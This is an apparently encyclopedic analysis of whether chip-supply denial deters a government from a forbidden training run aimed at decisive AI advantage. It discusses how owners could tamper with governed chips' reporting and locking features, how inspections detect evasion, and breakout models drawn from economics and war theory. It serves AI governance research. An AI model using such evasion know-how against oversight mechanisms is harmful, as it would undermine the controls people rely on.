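# Why cutting off chip supply may not deter a bid for decisive AI advantage

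## What supply denial is and whom it is meant to deter

Supply denial is a penalty in which the seller of AI chips refuses further chips, parts or servicing to a buyer it has caught breaking rules on AI. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, only a few companies can make them, and a buyer who wants to stay near the front has to keep buying more. Researchers and think tanks have therefore proposed selling chips with built-in safeguards that limit or report how the owner uses the hardware. A determined owner could probably disable these safeguards, so the seller has to give the owner a reason not to, and the most obvious one is the threat of cutting off supply.

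The dispute concerns one kind of buyer, such as a hypothetical government that has a large stock of these chips and is bound by a treaty forbidding training runs above a certain size. Its engineers think they can disable the safeguards, and its leaders think a single forbidden run would give them a system so capable that no rival could catch up. The seller has announced that anyone who tampers will never get another chip. That is a serious threat to a buyer who plans to compete for the next twenty years, but it is less clear why it should worry leaders who expect one run to end the competition.

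### Governed chips and tampering

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in features that limit or report how its owner uses it. Similar features are already common in consumer products. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications. On an AI chip, the features could give outsiders evidence of, for instance, how much computation a training run used, without exposing the owner's data. They could also stop the chip from working under certain conditions, such as when the seller does not renew its operating licence or switches it off remotely.

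*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a detailed design of the reporting kind. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would pause the chip at random moments and record a fingerprint of whatever part of the model is in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the owner for the training records behind them. An owner who could not supply matching records would have to explain why.

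Tampering means altering a governed chip, or its firmware, so that these features stop working. The owner has most of the advantages, because the chip sits in the owner's building and nobody limits the time or tools available. Shavit writes that hardware specialists generally accept that unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections. Hiding the tampering is much harder, because most hardware attacks leave physical damage that an inspector has a good chance of finding, especially if the chip's packaging is designed to show signs of opening. CNAS therefore distinguishes tamper-evident chips, which keep a permanent trace of any attempt, from tamper-proof chips, which resist it, and treats tamper evidence as the nearer-term goal. It estimated in 2024 that adequate hardware security would take leading firms between 18 months and four years.

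Later work gives little reason to expect tamper-proof chips soon. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), on-chip mechanisms will probably contain irreparable flaws without a major effort, which could extend to replacing millions of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that lock themselves when they detect tampering. This would make tampering harder, but an attacker could try to disable the lock too.

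Detection looks more promising, as the arithmetic in Shavit shows. An owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100-class chips who spends a year on a run of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations would use around 4,000 of them, or 4 per cent. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, a chip in the run has a 95 per cent chance of holding one after a month. A single random inspection therefore finds evidence with probability 0.04 × 0.95, or 0.038. The chance that sixty inspections all miss is (1 − 0.038)⁶⁰, or about 10 per cent, so sixty inspections a year give roughly a 90 per cent chance of exposure. This estimate assumes that the inspectors know of every chip the owner has, and it would not hold if the owner had a secret stockpile.

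Shavit's target is to detect a training run within thirty days after it ends, so the owner may well have the trained model before the seller learns of the run. To step in sooner, an inspector would have to lower the threshold and sample on a rolling basis.

### The suppliers

A seller's refusal to supply chips matters only if the buyer cannot get them elsewhere. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in 2023 that could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, which efficient training chips require. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. According to CNAS, the United States would mainly have to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan.

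The market has since become tighter. CNAS (2026) reports that an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more to rent now than it did several years ago, although computing power normally gets cheaper. It also reports that company leaders see manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck, and an executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, singled out the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Scarcity probably strengthens the threat, because a buyer is hurt more by losing its place in the queue, and the seller gives up little by refusing when other customers will take the chips.

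Supply denial still has gaps. Aarne and Petrie describe widespread smuggling after the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023 and closed legal loopholes. A state with its own chip factories could also return to making ungoverned chips, though slowly enough for others to react. And the seller cannot cut off supply over tampering it doesn't know about. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require exporters to report credible evidence of tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The bill would also require location checks within 180 days, with a study of anti-tamper features to follow.

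### Punishment under the name of denial

Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Denial persuades a would-be violator that the attempt will fail, and punishment persuades it that the consequences will cost more than the attempt is worth. A chip that simply cannot run a forbidden job deters by denial. Supply denial, in spite of its name, deters by punishment: the seller withholds later chips, while the forbidden run goes ahead on chips that the buyer already owns. (The line blurs a little for a long run in which many chips fail, since a buyer without spare parts might not finish.)

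Aarne and Petrie explain why a system of governed chips is hard to run without punishment. They write that it could work without punishment or a register of owners if the chips were perfectly tamper-proof, could always block violations, and ungoverned chips elsewhere were not a concern. They consider this very unlikely when governments first come to rely on the technology. If the chips only report, the owner can stop reporting at any moment, so compliance depends on a penalty from outside the chip. Their first example of such a penalty is "blocking further sales of chips". They assume that retaliation will deter any tampering that inspectors can detect, but concede that the actors most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to respond to sanctions.

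*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which covers the same technology, sets a matching security standard that circumvention should cost more than it gains "for most actors in most circumstances". That is a sensible target for engineers, but it leaves out a buyer seeking decisive AI advantage, whose expected gain is far larger than that of most actors.

### The covert adversary

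The model behind Shavit's inspections also leaves out the buyer who would break the rule openly. In it, the inspected party is a "covert adversary", a term from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Such a party may gain from breaking the rule, but will do so only "if they can still appear compliant". Shavit allows for it to have government hackers, attack the supply chain, and be willing to pay double the computing cost of the run to escape detection.

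An inspector's job is far easier when an attacker has to stay hidden. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on the forum LessWrong, points out that an open attacker can try as often as it likes, whereas a covert one loses if it is detected even once. The draft also gives Aumann and Lindell's condition for deterrence, which is that the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain. A buyer who expects victory to wipe out most of that loss would put a much smaller figure into the calculation, and then even certain detection might not deter. The draft does not pursue this because it assumes that members of an agreement will wish to stay covert even in the worst case.

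Most violators probably would act in secret, as is assumed. A company that breaks the law faces civil and criminal penalties, and a state that cheats on a treaty may lead its rivals to abandon the treaty too. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect attempts to evade a ban on large training runs to be covert, but warn that some actors may see a strategic benefit in violation. Designers of chip safeguards sometimes allow for open violators as well. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) treats a secret private project with a budget of perhaps a billion dollars as the main threat, and a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as the "ambitious" one.

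The buyer in dispute falls somewhere between. It hides during the run, because early exposure could bring a response that stops it, but it no longer cares about hiding once it has won. A secret or sudden violation meant to gain a lead before others can respond is called a breakout. Shavit's inspectors aim to make exposure very likely within a month of the run's end, but by then the buyer would not mind. Speed therefore matters as much as certainty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) holds that harmful defection becomes much more likely unless states catch defectors quickly as well as reliably.

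### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that rivals can no longer stop its holder from getting what it wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into the debate on AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he defined it more strongly, as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The weaker definition is enough for the argument about chips, because a holder that rivals can't stop can presumably also get chips that others would rather not sell.

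Aarne and Petrie describe how an early advantage in AI could speed up the development of better AI, and how laggards might find it practically impossible to catch up while that growth continued. People disagree on whether a single training run could start this process. But deterrence depends on expectations, so belief in a decisive advantage weakens the threat of a supply cutoff equally whether or not the belief is correct.

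Growth of this sort uses three kinds of computing power. Training compute is used to produce a model, which at the largest scale takes thousands of specialised chips, connected by very fast links, working together for weeks or months. Deployment compute is used to run the finished model, and it determines how many copies can work at once. Running a model requires much less communication between chips than training one, and Shavit warns that an illegally trained model, once copied, could run on consumer graphics cards. Scher and Thiergart suggest making use of this difference by putting chips in small groups (128 in their example) whose outside connections are fast enough to serve text to users but too slow for the groups to train a model together. Research compute is used for experiments and for AI systems that help to find better methods. Aarne and Petrie point out that a state with more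 chips could devote them to this work even under a cap on training runs.

The same chip can do all of these jobs in turn. When the forbidden run ends, the buyer can use all its chips for deployment and research. Refusing to sell it more only stops it from replacing those chips or adding to them.

The case against relying on supply denial then goes as follows.

1. The penalty lies in the future. The seller can act only after finding the violation, and can withhold only chips that the buyer does not yet have.
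2. The penalty hurts only a buyer who still needs supply at that point.
3. A buyer with a decisive strategic advantage may not need it, because such a buyer could build its own chips, take them, or deal with sellers who no longer dare refuse.

A buyer confident of winning decisively would therefore have little to fear from the threat. The first two steps of this argument are hard to dispute. The third depends on how soon victory would free the winner from its suppliers. The main objection to the third step is that a violator would still need chips to run and improve the models it had trained, so a cut-off would hurt it while it was still trying to turn its lead into a victory.

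## When a future penalty outweighs a present prize in theory

Economists and political scientists studied threats of this kind long before anyone proposed governed chips, mostly in price-fixing firms, criminals and rival states. Each of these weighs a gain now against a loss later. A buyer of AI chips does the same, except that the forbidden run may also change how much the later loss hurts.

### The repeated game

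The simplest version is a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other again and again and each can respond to what the other did before. Suppose a buyer can break the rules once for a gain of g, after which the seller cuts it off and it loses c in every later period. The buyer cares somewhat less about the future than about the present, so it multiplies each loss by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every period it has to wait. Next period's loss counts as δc, the one after as δ²c, and so on. The series adds up to δc/(1−δ), so the buyer complies if

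g ≤ δc/(1−δ).

With c = 0.3 and δ = 0.9, the future loss comes to 2.7, nine times the loss in a single period. A patient buyer would give up a fairly large gain to avoid that. At δ = 0.5, the same losses total only 0.3, and the threat would deter only minor violations.

The weight that expected later dealings have in a present choice is usually called the shadow of the future. Impatience shortens it, and so does the chance that the dealings will end for an outside reason, such as a war or the arrival of a new supplier. If the buyer puts that chance at one in ten each period, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the future loss falls from 2.7 to about 1.3.

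The violation itself can have the same effect. Suppose it has a probability p of ending the buyer's need for the seller's chips. The expected loss is then (1−p) × 2.7, so a gain of 1.5 is worth taking once p exceeds 0.44. A threat to refuse the same chips for the same number of years therefore comfortably deters a buyer that estimates p at 20 per cent, but not one that estimates it at 50 per cent.

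This resembles the last-round problem in repeated dealings. If both parties know which round is the last, neither has later dealings to lose by cheating in it, so both cheat. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, they cheat there too, and so on back to the first round. A decisive run differs from a fixed last round because it happens only if the buyer chooses it. A buyer who complies still has a long future with the seller, so the arrangement need not unravel from the start. But if the buyer expects someone else to win soon, it expects the dealings to end whatever it does, and the backward reasoning applies again.

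### A model of one forbidden run

In the calculation above, the gain of 1.5 stays the same whatever the chance of winning, although a buyer who breaks the rules in order to win gets most of its gain only if it does win. The following model corrects this. It is this reference's own, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates. Everything the buyer expects from obeying the rules and staying in the market has a value of 1, and five quantities describe the alternative:

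- p is the chance that the bid succeeds.
- W is the value of success, so W = 2 means that winning is worth twice as much as complying.
- K is the loss from being cut off.
- q is the chance that the seller detects the violation and applies the penalty.
- λ, the remaining dependence, is the share of K that the violator still feels after its bid has succeeded. At λ = 0 victory frees the buyer from its suppliers completely, and at λ = 1 a winner suffers from the cut-off as much as a loser does.

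A failed bid leaves the buyer where it would have been anyway, minus the penalty. The expected value of violating is therefore pW + (1−p) − qK[(1−p) + λp], and the buyer compares this with 1. The threat deters when

p(W−1) < qK[1−(1−λ)p].

The left side is the expected gain. On the right is the expected penalty, and the square bracket holds the share of it that the buyer thinks it will actually feel. Solving for p gives the critical success chance,

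p* = qK/[(W−1)+qK(1−λ)].

A buyer that rates its chances above p* goes ahead. The results below assume certain detection (q = 1) and a cut-off that causes a loss equal to 30 per cent of the value of compliance (K = 0.3).

| Value of success | p* at λ = 0 | p* at λ = 0.5 | p* at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1.5 | 37.5% | 46% | 60% |
| W = 2 | 23% | 26% | 30% |
| W = 10 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

A winner's remaining dependence on its suppliers matters a good deal when the prize is modest. At W = 1.5, a buyer with a 50 per cent chance of success would violate if victory freed it from its suppliers and comply if it didn't. At W = 10, dependence makes little difference, because a winner gains nine times the value of compliance and loses only 0.3. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 multiplies p* by 1 + qK/(W−1), so the effect shrinks as the prize grows relative to the penalty.

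The reply that a violator would still need chips is weak if it means only that a winner would miss them. That is a claim about λ, which matters little to a buyer who expects an enormous prize. The reply is much stronger if a shortage of chips would also make victory less likely or less valuable. For example, a buyer with a 30 per cent chance of success, W = 2 and λ = 0 violates, because p* is 23 per cent. If the cut-off would leave it with too few chips to exploit the new model quickly, and this halves its chance of success to 15 per cent, it complies. Similarly, if the shortage reduced the prize from 10 to 2, p* would rise from 3 to 23 per cent.

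In these cases, supply denial works partly by making the attempt more likely to fail. For that to happen, the seller must withhold chips that the violator needs before its lead is secure. How much deployment compute a violator needs, and how soon, has to be measured.

Better detection helps less once inspectors are already good. Lowering q from 1 to 0.9, roughly what Shavit's sixty inspections a year would achieve, only reduces the 23 per cent figure to 21. But q also includes the seller's willingness to act, so if the seller might give way under pressure, q could be much lower than its inspectors' skill suggests.

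### The ceiling on a penalty

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economic analysis of law enforcement first published in 1968, shows when a larger penalty can make a weak threat effective. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their chances, exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. The offender always keeps the proceeds but is punished only if convicted. Becker writes that if deterrence were the only aim, the state could raise the chance of conviction close to 1 and make the punishment exceed the gain.

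Becker argues against this because police and courts are expensive, and punishments such as prison also burden the society that imposes them. A risk-neutral offender responds only to the chance of punishment multiplied by its size, so a state could save money by catching fewer people and punishing them more severely. Supply denial looks good by this standard because it costs the seller little, and the threat costs nothing if nobody violates.

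Making the punishment exceed the gain is difficult. If a buyer has even odds of winning a prize of W = 10 and would no longer depend on the seller after winning, only a K above 9 would deter it, which is nine times the whole value it expected from complying. Even if the buyer remained fully dependent (λ = 1), K would have to exceed 4.5. A seller can withhold only what it sells, so the loss from a cut-off cannot plausibly exceed the whole value of compliance, which is 1. At K = 1, the threat would deter only buyers with less than about a 10 per cent chance of success.

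Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) studies the same kind of ceiling in accident law. A "judgment proof" party is one who cannot pay in full for the harm it has caused. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In his model, when the law holds injurers liable for every accident, those with very few assets take no care, and injurers take more care as their assets grow.

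The value of future supply limits the penalty a seller can impose on a chip buyer, much as assets limit what Shavell's injurers can be made to pay. Threatening a harsher penalty adds nothing unless the seller or its allies have another way to inflict it. Shavell's injurers also have the same assets before and after an accident, whereas a buyer who wins a decisive advantage may escape even the penalty of losing supply.

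Writers on accident law have often grouped offenders who cannot pay with offenders who are never caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction is useful here because the two problems have different remedies. More inspectors and tamper-evident packaging raise q but do not change the ceiling on K.

One remedy for a low ceiling is to make people put something at stake before they start. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that requiring a minimum level of assets may improve decisions about harmful activities, although it undesirably keeps out some parties with few assets. A chip seller could similarly require a large deposit, which would raise K. But a buyer whose bid succeeded would lose the deposit only if it could not recover it by force or pressure, so λ matters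 for the deposit as well.

Shavell's 1986 model also has a result that favors the seller. It compares strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any accident, with negligence, under which an injurer pays only if it took too little care. Negligence gives a stronger incentive, because taking proper care removes the liability instead of just making it less likely. Assets smaller than the harm can therefore be enough to make an injurer take full care. Supply denial resembles the negligence rule, as long as a buyer who obeys can be sure of getting its chips.

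Buyers may doubt that complying will protect their supply. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that most "conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations". Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, takes this as an early statement of the bargaining approach to war. A threat to stop selling is half of a bargain, and the other half is a promise to keep selling to those who comply. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of losing its supply even if it complies, perhaps because export policy changes. Complying is then worth 1 − 0.2K, which weakens the threat. In the example with W = 2 and λ = 0, the critical success chance drops from 23 to 18 per cent.

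### Unusually large temptations

A threat that has worked for years can fail when the prize is unusually large. Firms in a small industry can keep prices high without a contract if each expects any cheating to start a price war. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) examines how this arrangement holds up as demand changes. If N equal firms share a market, one that slightly undercuts the others takes all the customers and earns about N times its usual profit. Its extra gain is about N − 1 times that profit, which is largest when demand is high. The punishment is the profit the firm loses in later periods, which depends on average future demand and is therefore the same in a boom as in a slump.

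Suppose three firms each earn 10 in a normal year and 15 in a boom, and a price war would cost each of them 25 in total. Cheating brings an extra 20 in a normal year, so the threat of a price war deters it. In a boom it brings an extra 30, and the same threat is too small. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms anticipate this and, because they cannot increase the punishment, lower their prices in good times until cheating is no longer worth it.

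Rotemberg and Saloner offer suggestive historical evidence. Price wars among American railways in the 1880s and carmakers in the 1950s happened when demand was high, and cement prices moved against the business cycle. They acknowledge that industry folklore puts price wars in recessions, and that one could build a model to match it. Still, the mechanism needs only a fixed penalty and a varying prize, and supply denial has both. The value of future chips changes fairly slowly, while the apparent value of a single training run could jump after a research breakthrough. Preserving the threat at such a moment would require making the prize smaller, for instance by ensuring that rivals are too close behind for one run to give a decisive advantage.

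A breakout is harder to deter than a price cut in one respect. A firm that cheats in a boom still has to endure the price war afterwards, but a successful violator may escape the penalty, so the gain rises while the expected penalty falls. Rotemberg and Saloner describe the extreme case, in which firms expect no future profits whether or not they cooperate, so each period is in effect a one-shot game.

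They also require that the punishment be one the other firms would be willing to carry out when the time came. Likewise, λ, the winner's remaining dependence, reflects both its need for foreign chips and the seller's willingness to cut off supply. A winner might still need foreign chips for years, but if the seller would not dare to refuse a state with a decisive lead, the winner faces no penalty and λ is zero.

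### Promises that victory would cancel

A buyer and a seller who both want to avoid a breakout might negotiate. The seller could offer more chips or a share in the benefits of its own AI, and the buyer could promise to remain a good customer whatever it learned. Theories of war suggest why such deals can fail even when both sides want them.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, starts from the observation that war is costly, so there is almost always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. He finds essentially two reasons why rational states might fail to reach one. They may have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or they may face a commitment problem, in which neither side can trust the other to keep a settlement they both prefer.

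In the standard case, one state is rising and another is declining. According to Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both would prefer a guarantee that the rising state will not exploit its later strength, but both know the guarantee will be worthless once that state is dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can.

Powell derives a condition for this from a model in which two states divide a benefit of size 1 in every period. Either can fight at any time to lock in an expected share, but fighting destroys a fraction d of all the benefits. A state that expects to grow stronger can offer its rival a larger share to prevent an attack, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less in future than it could then get by fighting. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, which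 is the total to be divided minus what the two sides together could secure by fighting. If the states are patient and one side's chance of victory is about to rise by Δ, its rival attacks when Δ(1−d) > d.

With δ = 0.9, for example, the stream of benefits is worth 10. Suppose fighting destroys a fifth of it and the declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning today. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 to the declining state. If the rising state's chance of winning will jump from 40 to 90 per cent, it will afterwards insist on at least 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. That leaves 2.8 for the declining state, worth 2.5 today. Even if the rising state also gives up the whole of the current period's benefit, it can credibly offer only about 3.5. This is less than 4.8, so the declining state fights. If the rising state's chance were going to reach only 50 per cent, it could offer 6.4, and there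 would be peace.

Under this condition, rivals can bargain over small or slow changes in power, and the prospect of a very destructive war prevents attacks even when power shifts rapidly. If fighting would destroy half of what is at stake, no change in the odds of winning is big enough to cause an attack. But a breakout need not involve fighting, and the violator might lose little by comparison, so this restraint may be missing.

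Buyers and sellers of chips both face a commitment problem. A buyer on the verge of a decisive lead cannot credibly promise to keep respecting its rivals' interests, which gives those rivals a reason to act first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this contributes to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any one state develops superintelligence. A seller has the same problem when it promises continued supply. If its own country pulls far ahead, customers may doubt that the supply will continue, and those who doubt it have less to lose from being cut off.

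The p, W and K model leaves out one way that remaining dependence could help. A winner that still needed foreign chips would have a reason to keep its promises after winning, so rivals could believe at least some of them.

Whether power shifts smoothly or in jumps also makes a large difference. Powell discusses a second model by Fearon, in which states bargain over territory that itself confers military strength. If each small concession changes the balance only slightly, the weaker side gives ground step by step and nobody fights. War can break out when one concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in strength. Powell finds that the jump must be fairly large, at least d/(1−d), when fighting destroys a fixed share of the benefits, and he thinks jumps of that size are less plausible for territory. Like territory, computing power is both a source of strength and an object of bargaining,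 and believing that a single training run could be decisive means believing that it could cause a very large jump.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that this account does not explain how costly fighting resolves the commitment problem. Two states that distrusted each other before a war may distrust each other after it. Similarly, if a forbidden run brings a lead of a few months, the buyer then faces the same rivals, who now have proof that it breaks agreements, so the violation solves its problem only if the lead lasts.

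### When patience makes violation more attractive

In the repeated game at the start of this section, a patient buyer was easier to deter. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) describes a setting where a longer future has the opposite effect. Both sides are rational and correctly informed, and both have a short-run incentive to settle. But if doing better than an opponent today also means doing better tomorrow, the rewards of war compound. A settlement divides what is available now and gives up the chance of a permanent advantage. Skaperdas (2006) contrasts this with armed peace, which tends to preserve the status quo.

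A small change to the repeated game reproduces the effect. In this version, a buyer that violates loses 0.5 at once, in money and effort. The violation has a 30 per cent chance of success, which brings a gain of 1 in every later period; if it fails, the buyer loses 0.3 in every later period. The average gain per later period is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.09. At δ = 0.8 these gains add up to 0.36, less than the initial loss of 0.5, so the buyer complies. At δ = 0.9 they add up to 0.81, so it violates. A more patient buyer gives more weight to both the future penalty and the future prize, and here the expected prize is larger.

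So a government that plans for decades may not be deterred by a threat that unfolds over decades. It will be deterred if it expects to compete on roughly level terms throughout. But if it expects early leads in AI to grow, it has a reason to gamble that a short-sighted government would ignore. Relatedly, Powell notes that a state may prefer fighting if the cost of deterring a rival forever exceeds the expected cost of removing the threat. A buyer who finds permanent compliance and vigilance burdensome might see a bid for decisive advantage as a way to end both.

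### Uncertain odds

Nobody knows p, the chance that a forbidden run would bring a decisive lead, but in the model this uncertainty does not make leaders more cautious. Both sides of the condition change in proportion to p, so only the average estimate matters. Leaders who think that p is equally likely to be 5 or 45 per cent behave as if it were 25 per cent, which is just enough for them to violate when W = 2 and λ = 0.

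Doubts about the size of the prize may do even less to deter a bid. Suppose leaders think a successful run has a 90 per cent chance of being worth no more than compliance, which is worth 1, and a 10 per cent chance of being worth 100. The average is 10.9, and p* is about 3 per cent. A minority opinion within a government could drive the decision if the possible prize is big enough.

The seller and the buyer may also disagree about the odds. Fearon writes that before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders believed they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. The two estimates added up to more than 1. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about its own untested army. It had no good way to share this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the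 war plan would have spoiled it.

A buyer's engineers likewise know more than the seller does about how close they are to disabling a chip's safeguards. If the seller estimates p at 10 per cent and the buyer estimates it at 40, a penalty that looks ample to the seller will fail to deter the buyer. Talking may not close the gap. In Fearon's model, an announcement reveals nothing if making it requires no sacrifice or risk, because a state would say whatever got it the best result. A seller would presumably insist that one run could never bring a lasting lead, whether or not that was true.

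### Aversion to risk

The calculations so far treat a 10 per cent chance of winning 10 as equal in value to a certain 1. Many governments would disagree, so the model may make gambling look too attractive. Suppose instead that the buyer is risk-averse, with a logarithmic utility function, and so is indifferent to a gamble with equal chances of doubling or halving its position. With K = 0.3, q = 1 and λ = 0, the critical success chance then rises from 23 to 34 per cent at W = 2, and from 3 to 13 per cent at W = 10.

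This helps the seller, because a cautious government needs to be about four times as confident before it gambles on the larger prize. But the required confidence is only 13 per cent, and remaining dependence still makes almost no difference to it, since λ = 1 gives 14 per cent.

The relevant leaders also may not be cautious. Judges commonly believe that the chance of conviction deters criminals more than the severity of the sentence. In Becker's framework, this implies that offenders like risk, at least in the range of punishments they face. Governments that attempt a breakout would also be a selected group, since those that dislike gambling would mostly have complied.

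### The fear of being overtaken

The model has so far given compliance a safe value of 1. But a buyer may believe that if it complies, someone else will make the forbidden run and win, so its choice is between cheating and losing. This belief changes the result more than uncertainty or caution does.

Let V be the value of compliance to a buyer that allows for the danger of being overtaken. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that a rival will win and leave it with nothing, V is 0.5. A failed bid leaves the buyer exposed to the same danger, so the critical success chance becomes qK/[(W−V)+qK(1−λ)]. With W = 2, K = 0.3, q = 1 and λ = 0, this chance falls from 23 to 17 per cent. Future chips are probably worth less to a buyer who may soon be beaten. If K shrinks in the same proportion as V, to 0.15, the critical chance falls to 9 per cent.

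Fear can also tempt a buyer to cheat when it otherwise would not. For a buyer that wants only to keep what it has, W = 1, and cheating gains it nothing if compliance is safe. But if it fears that compliance is unsafe and V falls to 0.5, it will cheat when it rates its chances of success above 37.5 per cent. Risk aversion deters cheating less here because complying is also a gamble.

The seller can respond by trying to raise V. If the buyer could verify that its rivals were also keeping to the rules, V would move back towards 1. In the example with W = 2 and K = 0.3, restoring V from 0.5 to 1 would strengthen the threat as much as raising the penalty from 0.3 to 0.45.

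## Game models of AI agreements and breakout

The calculations so far follow one buyer and treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed. Under a real agreement, rivals also choose whether to comply, cheat, or respond to someone else's cheating. Several researchers have modelled this as a game in which each side picks its best action given what the other side will do. None of these models includes a seller that punishes a violation by refusing further chips, but their payoffs show the gains from cheating that such a penalty would have to outweigh.

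### Fear of the race as the only penalty

Aarne and Petrie model two major powers that have agreed on limits to AI development. Each can keep to the limits or secretly break them. Once the other side discovers a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and both race until one wins. The prospect of that race is the only penalty. Continued cooperation has a value of 1, and three quantities describe the alternative:

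- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the side that defects first goes on to win.

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. The agreement is stable when defecting is worth less than cooperating:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

If U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, then U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) = 1.35, so a defector needs a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think inspections could make a chance that high very unlikely, because if others discover a defector quickly, it starts the race roughly level with them.

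The result depends heavily on U(W). At U(W) = 2, the defector needs only a 56 per cent chance of winning, so a small head start in an otherwise even race would be enough. Above about 2.2, the threshold drops below 50 per cent, and even instant detection cannot save the agreement because an even race is worth more to the defector than cooperation. A higher risk of catastrophe can offset this. At U(W) = 2, raising P(doom) to 33 per cent brings the threshold back to 75 per cent.

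Aarne and Petrie chose a U(W) of 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cares only about keeping its present position would have a U(W) near 1. One that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, depending on how much it expected to hold under cooperation. The buyer in dispute probably falls in the higher range.

They also state that cooperation is stable whatever the defector's odds if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). This does not follow from their inequality. A defector that is certain to win gets U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), which is below the cooperation payoff of 1 only if P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W). Both expressions give 50 per cent at U(W) = 2. At 1.5 the published condition is too strict, requiring 67 per cent instead of 33. At 10 it is far too lax, requiring 10 per cent instead of 90. With U(W) = 10, a 20 per cent risk and even odds of winning, defection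 is worth four times as much as cooperation, even though the published condition is met. The error does not affect their numerical examples, which use the inequality itself, but it makes the agreement look stronger than it is against a buyer that would gain a great deal from winning.

Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If losing the race were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 per cent threshold would fall to 68 per cent.

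Aarne and Petrie also compare two kinds of agreement. Under verification, chips report what they do, and a state that learns of a violation can start racing at once. Under built-in rules, chips block forbidden work, so a state that secretly bypasses the rules can run ahead while its rivals are still restricted. They therefore expect verification to be more stable, unless a violation could bring a decisive advantage before anyone could respond, in which case verification alone would be "unstable and dangerous". If verification were nearly instant, such a violation would have to succeed in perhaps a matter of hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in 2025. Slower inspections, such as those Shavit proposes, would give a violator much more time.

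### Gan's response window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, presents a model that focuses on how long rivals have to react to a violation. A leading country and a follower about six months behind it have agreed to stop advancing their AI while they continue safety research, and either can secretly resume. The response window runs from the start of a violation until a response can no longer restore the balance. If the follower breaks the agreement, Gan ends the window before the follower catches up with the leader's frozen systems, by the amount of time the leader needs to restart.

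Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The two split control equally if both pause or both race, while a successful violator takes all of it. Active development lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
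| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get by cooperating. Monitoring helps because a country that discovers a violation in time will restart its own programme, which leaves the violator with 1.0 instead of 3.2. If x is the chance of timely discovery, a violation is worth 3.2(1 − x) + 1.0x. This equals 2.5 when x is 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. With a 12-month window for timely discovery, monitoring that takes 31 months on average to discover a violation gives that chance.

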